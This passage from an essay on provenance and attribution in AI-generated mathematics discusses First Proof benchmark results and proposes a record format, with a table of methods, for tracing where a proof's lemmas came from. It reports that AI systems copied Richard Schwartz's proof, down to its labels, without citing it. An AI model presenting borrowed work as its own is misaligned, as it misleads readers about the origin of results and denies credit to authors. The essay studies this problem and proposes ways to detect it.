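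The tenth question asked for an efficient way to solve a large system of equations. The best machine answer was faster than the one by Tamara Kolda, who contributed the question. In *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, she writes that she became suspicious only because two AI systems had given similar solutions, neither with a citation for the technique. Although the answer to her question was unpublished, she did some "detective work" and found the main idea in an earlier paper by searching for a few technical terms. She does not know whether it is the only such paper.

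The organisers took more care with the second batch. They barred contributors from discussing their problems with any AI system unless its provider had agreed not to keep the data. They also tested the problems on several models beforehand and dropped two problems after the models' answers showed how closely those problems followed from published results.

One problem in that batch directly tested reuse of a method. Richard Schwartz had recently proved how short a strip of paper can be, relative to its width, and still be twisted into a Möbius band. For First Proof, he changed the setting so that a model could not simply apply his theorem. It would have to either find its own proof or recognise that his paper was relevant and adapt its argument.

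Three of the four systems solved the problem, all by adapting Schwartz's proof. Two did not cite his paper, though both reused his labels B, T, D and H, and one followed parts of the paper line by line. The third cited it only as background for another part of the solution. One reviewer, evidently Schwartz himself, found it "pretty shocking" that his paper was missing from a bibliography that included two older ones on the subject.

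Using the same four letters is much stronger evidence of causal origin than sharing a technique would be, because an independent author would have no reason to choose them. The organisers write that a human author who submitted such a solution would have been accused of plagiarism. Under the grading rules, however, missing citations alone could not bring a correct solution below "minor revisions". Referees flagged missing or incorrect references in at least 23 of the 39 solutions.

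First Proof scored attribution separately in its third batch, run in October. 30 expert reviewers judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions (First Proof, 2026). ProofCouncil, a system that uses Astra together with other models and checks their work, had adequate citations in seven. It also solved nine problems correctly, compared with Astra's seven, but cost $1,888 instead of $36. Existing models could therefore produce better citations, although the comparison does not show how much of the extra money went into finding them. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) links to the solutions, logs and referee reports, so others can check individual cases.

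Problems of this kind can be used only once. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that the system Ansatz passed all ten problems from the second batch by the study's own criterion, though it solved one only in part. The human solutions had been online for four months when the paper appeared in October. Checking the provenance of Ansatz's proofs would therefore require a log of what it opened, which the original test could partly do without.

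### A record for a proof with three lemmas

The invented proof about networks shows how the different kinds of evidence could fit into one record. Suppose it has three lemmas, one from Mathlib, one based on Ito's paper and one with no known source. The software fills in the sources consulted from the run log, Lean supplies the logical dependencies, and a person adds the results of a literature search:

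```
LEMMA 1   Adding up the number of links at every point gives
          twice the number of links.
  Logical dependency     SimpleGraph.sum_degrees_eq_twice_card_edges
                         (Mathlib)
  Source consulted       Mathlib file, opened at 10:04
  Match found afterwards not searched
  Unknown                who first published the lemma

LEMMA 2   A network of this kind with n points has at most 3n links.
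  Logical dependency     lemma 1, definition of the networks
  Source consulted       Ito (2019), opened at 10:31
  Match found afterwards Ito (2019), Theorem 4, same statement
  Unknown                whether anyone published it before Ito

LEMMA 3   A network of this kind splits into two parts with few
          links between them.
  Logical dependency     definition of the networks,
                         two textbook theorems
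  Source consulted       none in the log
  Match found afterwards none in TheoremSearch or Matlas, 12 June
  Unknown                what led the model to the lemma,
                         whether it was in the training data
```

"Not searched" and "none" are different entries because they justify different conclusions. Lemma 1 is standard material, and nobody has looked for its origin. Someone searched two named collections for the origin of lemma 3 and found none, so a later reader knows to search elsewhere.

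When a reader finds the splitting lemma in the 1968 paper, the author cites the paper under "match found afterwards". The author leaves the entry under "unknown" unchanged, though searching the training data or using influence functions might help narrow down the lemma's origin.

According to the log, the model opened Ito's paper nine minutes before it wrote lemma 2. Researchers could test whether the paper mattered by running the same model 20 times with access to it and 20 times without. If the lemma appeared in 15 runs with the paper and only two without it, the paper would be a likely source. The 40 runs would cost $144 at $3.60 each, the average price per problem of Astra's attempts in First Proof's third batch. Researchers can't run the same test for lemma 3, because they can't block a source that is already in the model's weights.

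The author could hash and time-stamp the whole record on the day of the run, with later findings as dated additions. The table shows what each method can contribute to such a record:

| Method | Logical dependency | Causal origin | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean proof term | Lemmas and axioms used | No | No |
| Signed run log | No | Prompts and sources during the run, but not training | Date of the run only |
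| Hash commitment | No | No | Possession by a date, but not publication |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Axioms only; lemmas stay hidden | No | Possession of a valid proof |
| Literature search | No | No | Earliest match found so far |
| Searchable training data | No | Whether a similar text was available to the model | May reveal an earlier publication |
| Proof of training data | No | Whether the listed data produced the weights | No |
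| Marker text | No | Whether a particular draft entered training | No |
| Model with an early cutoff | No | Whether a model can find the proof without a later source | No |
| Problem with an unpublished answer | No | Rules out copying the finished answer, but not its method | Referees may recognise earlier work |
| Repeated runs with a source blocked | No | Whether access to the source makes the lemma more likely | No |
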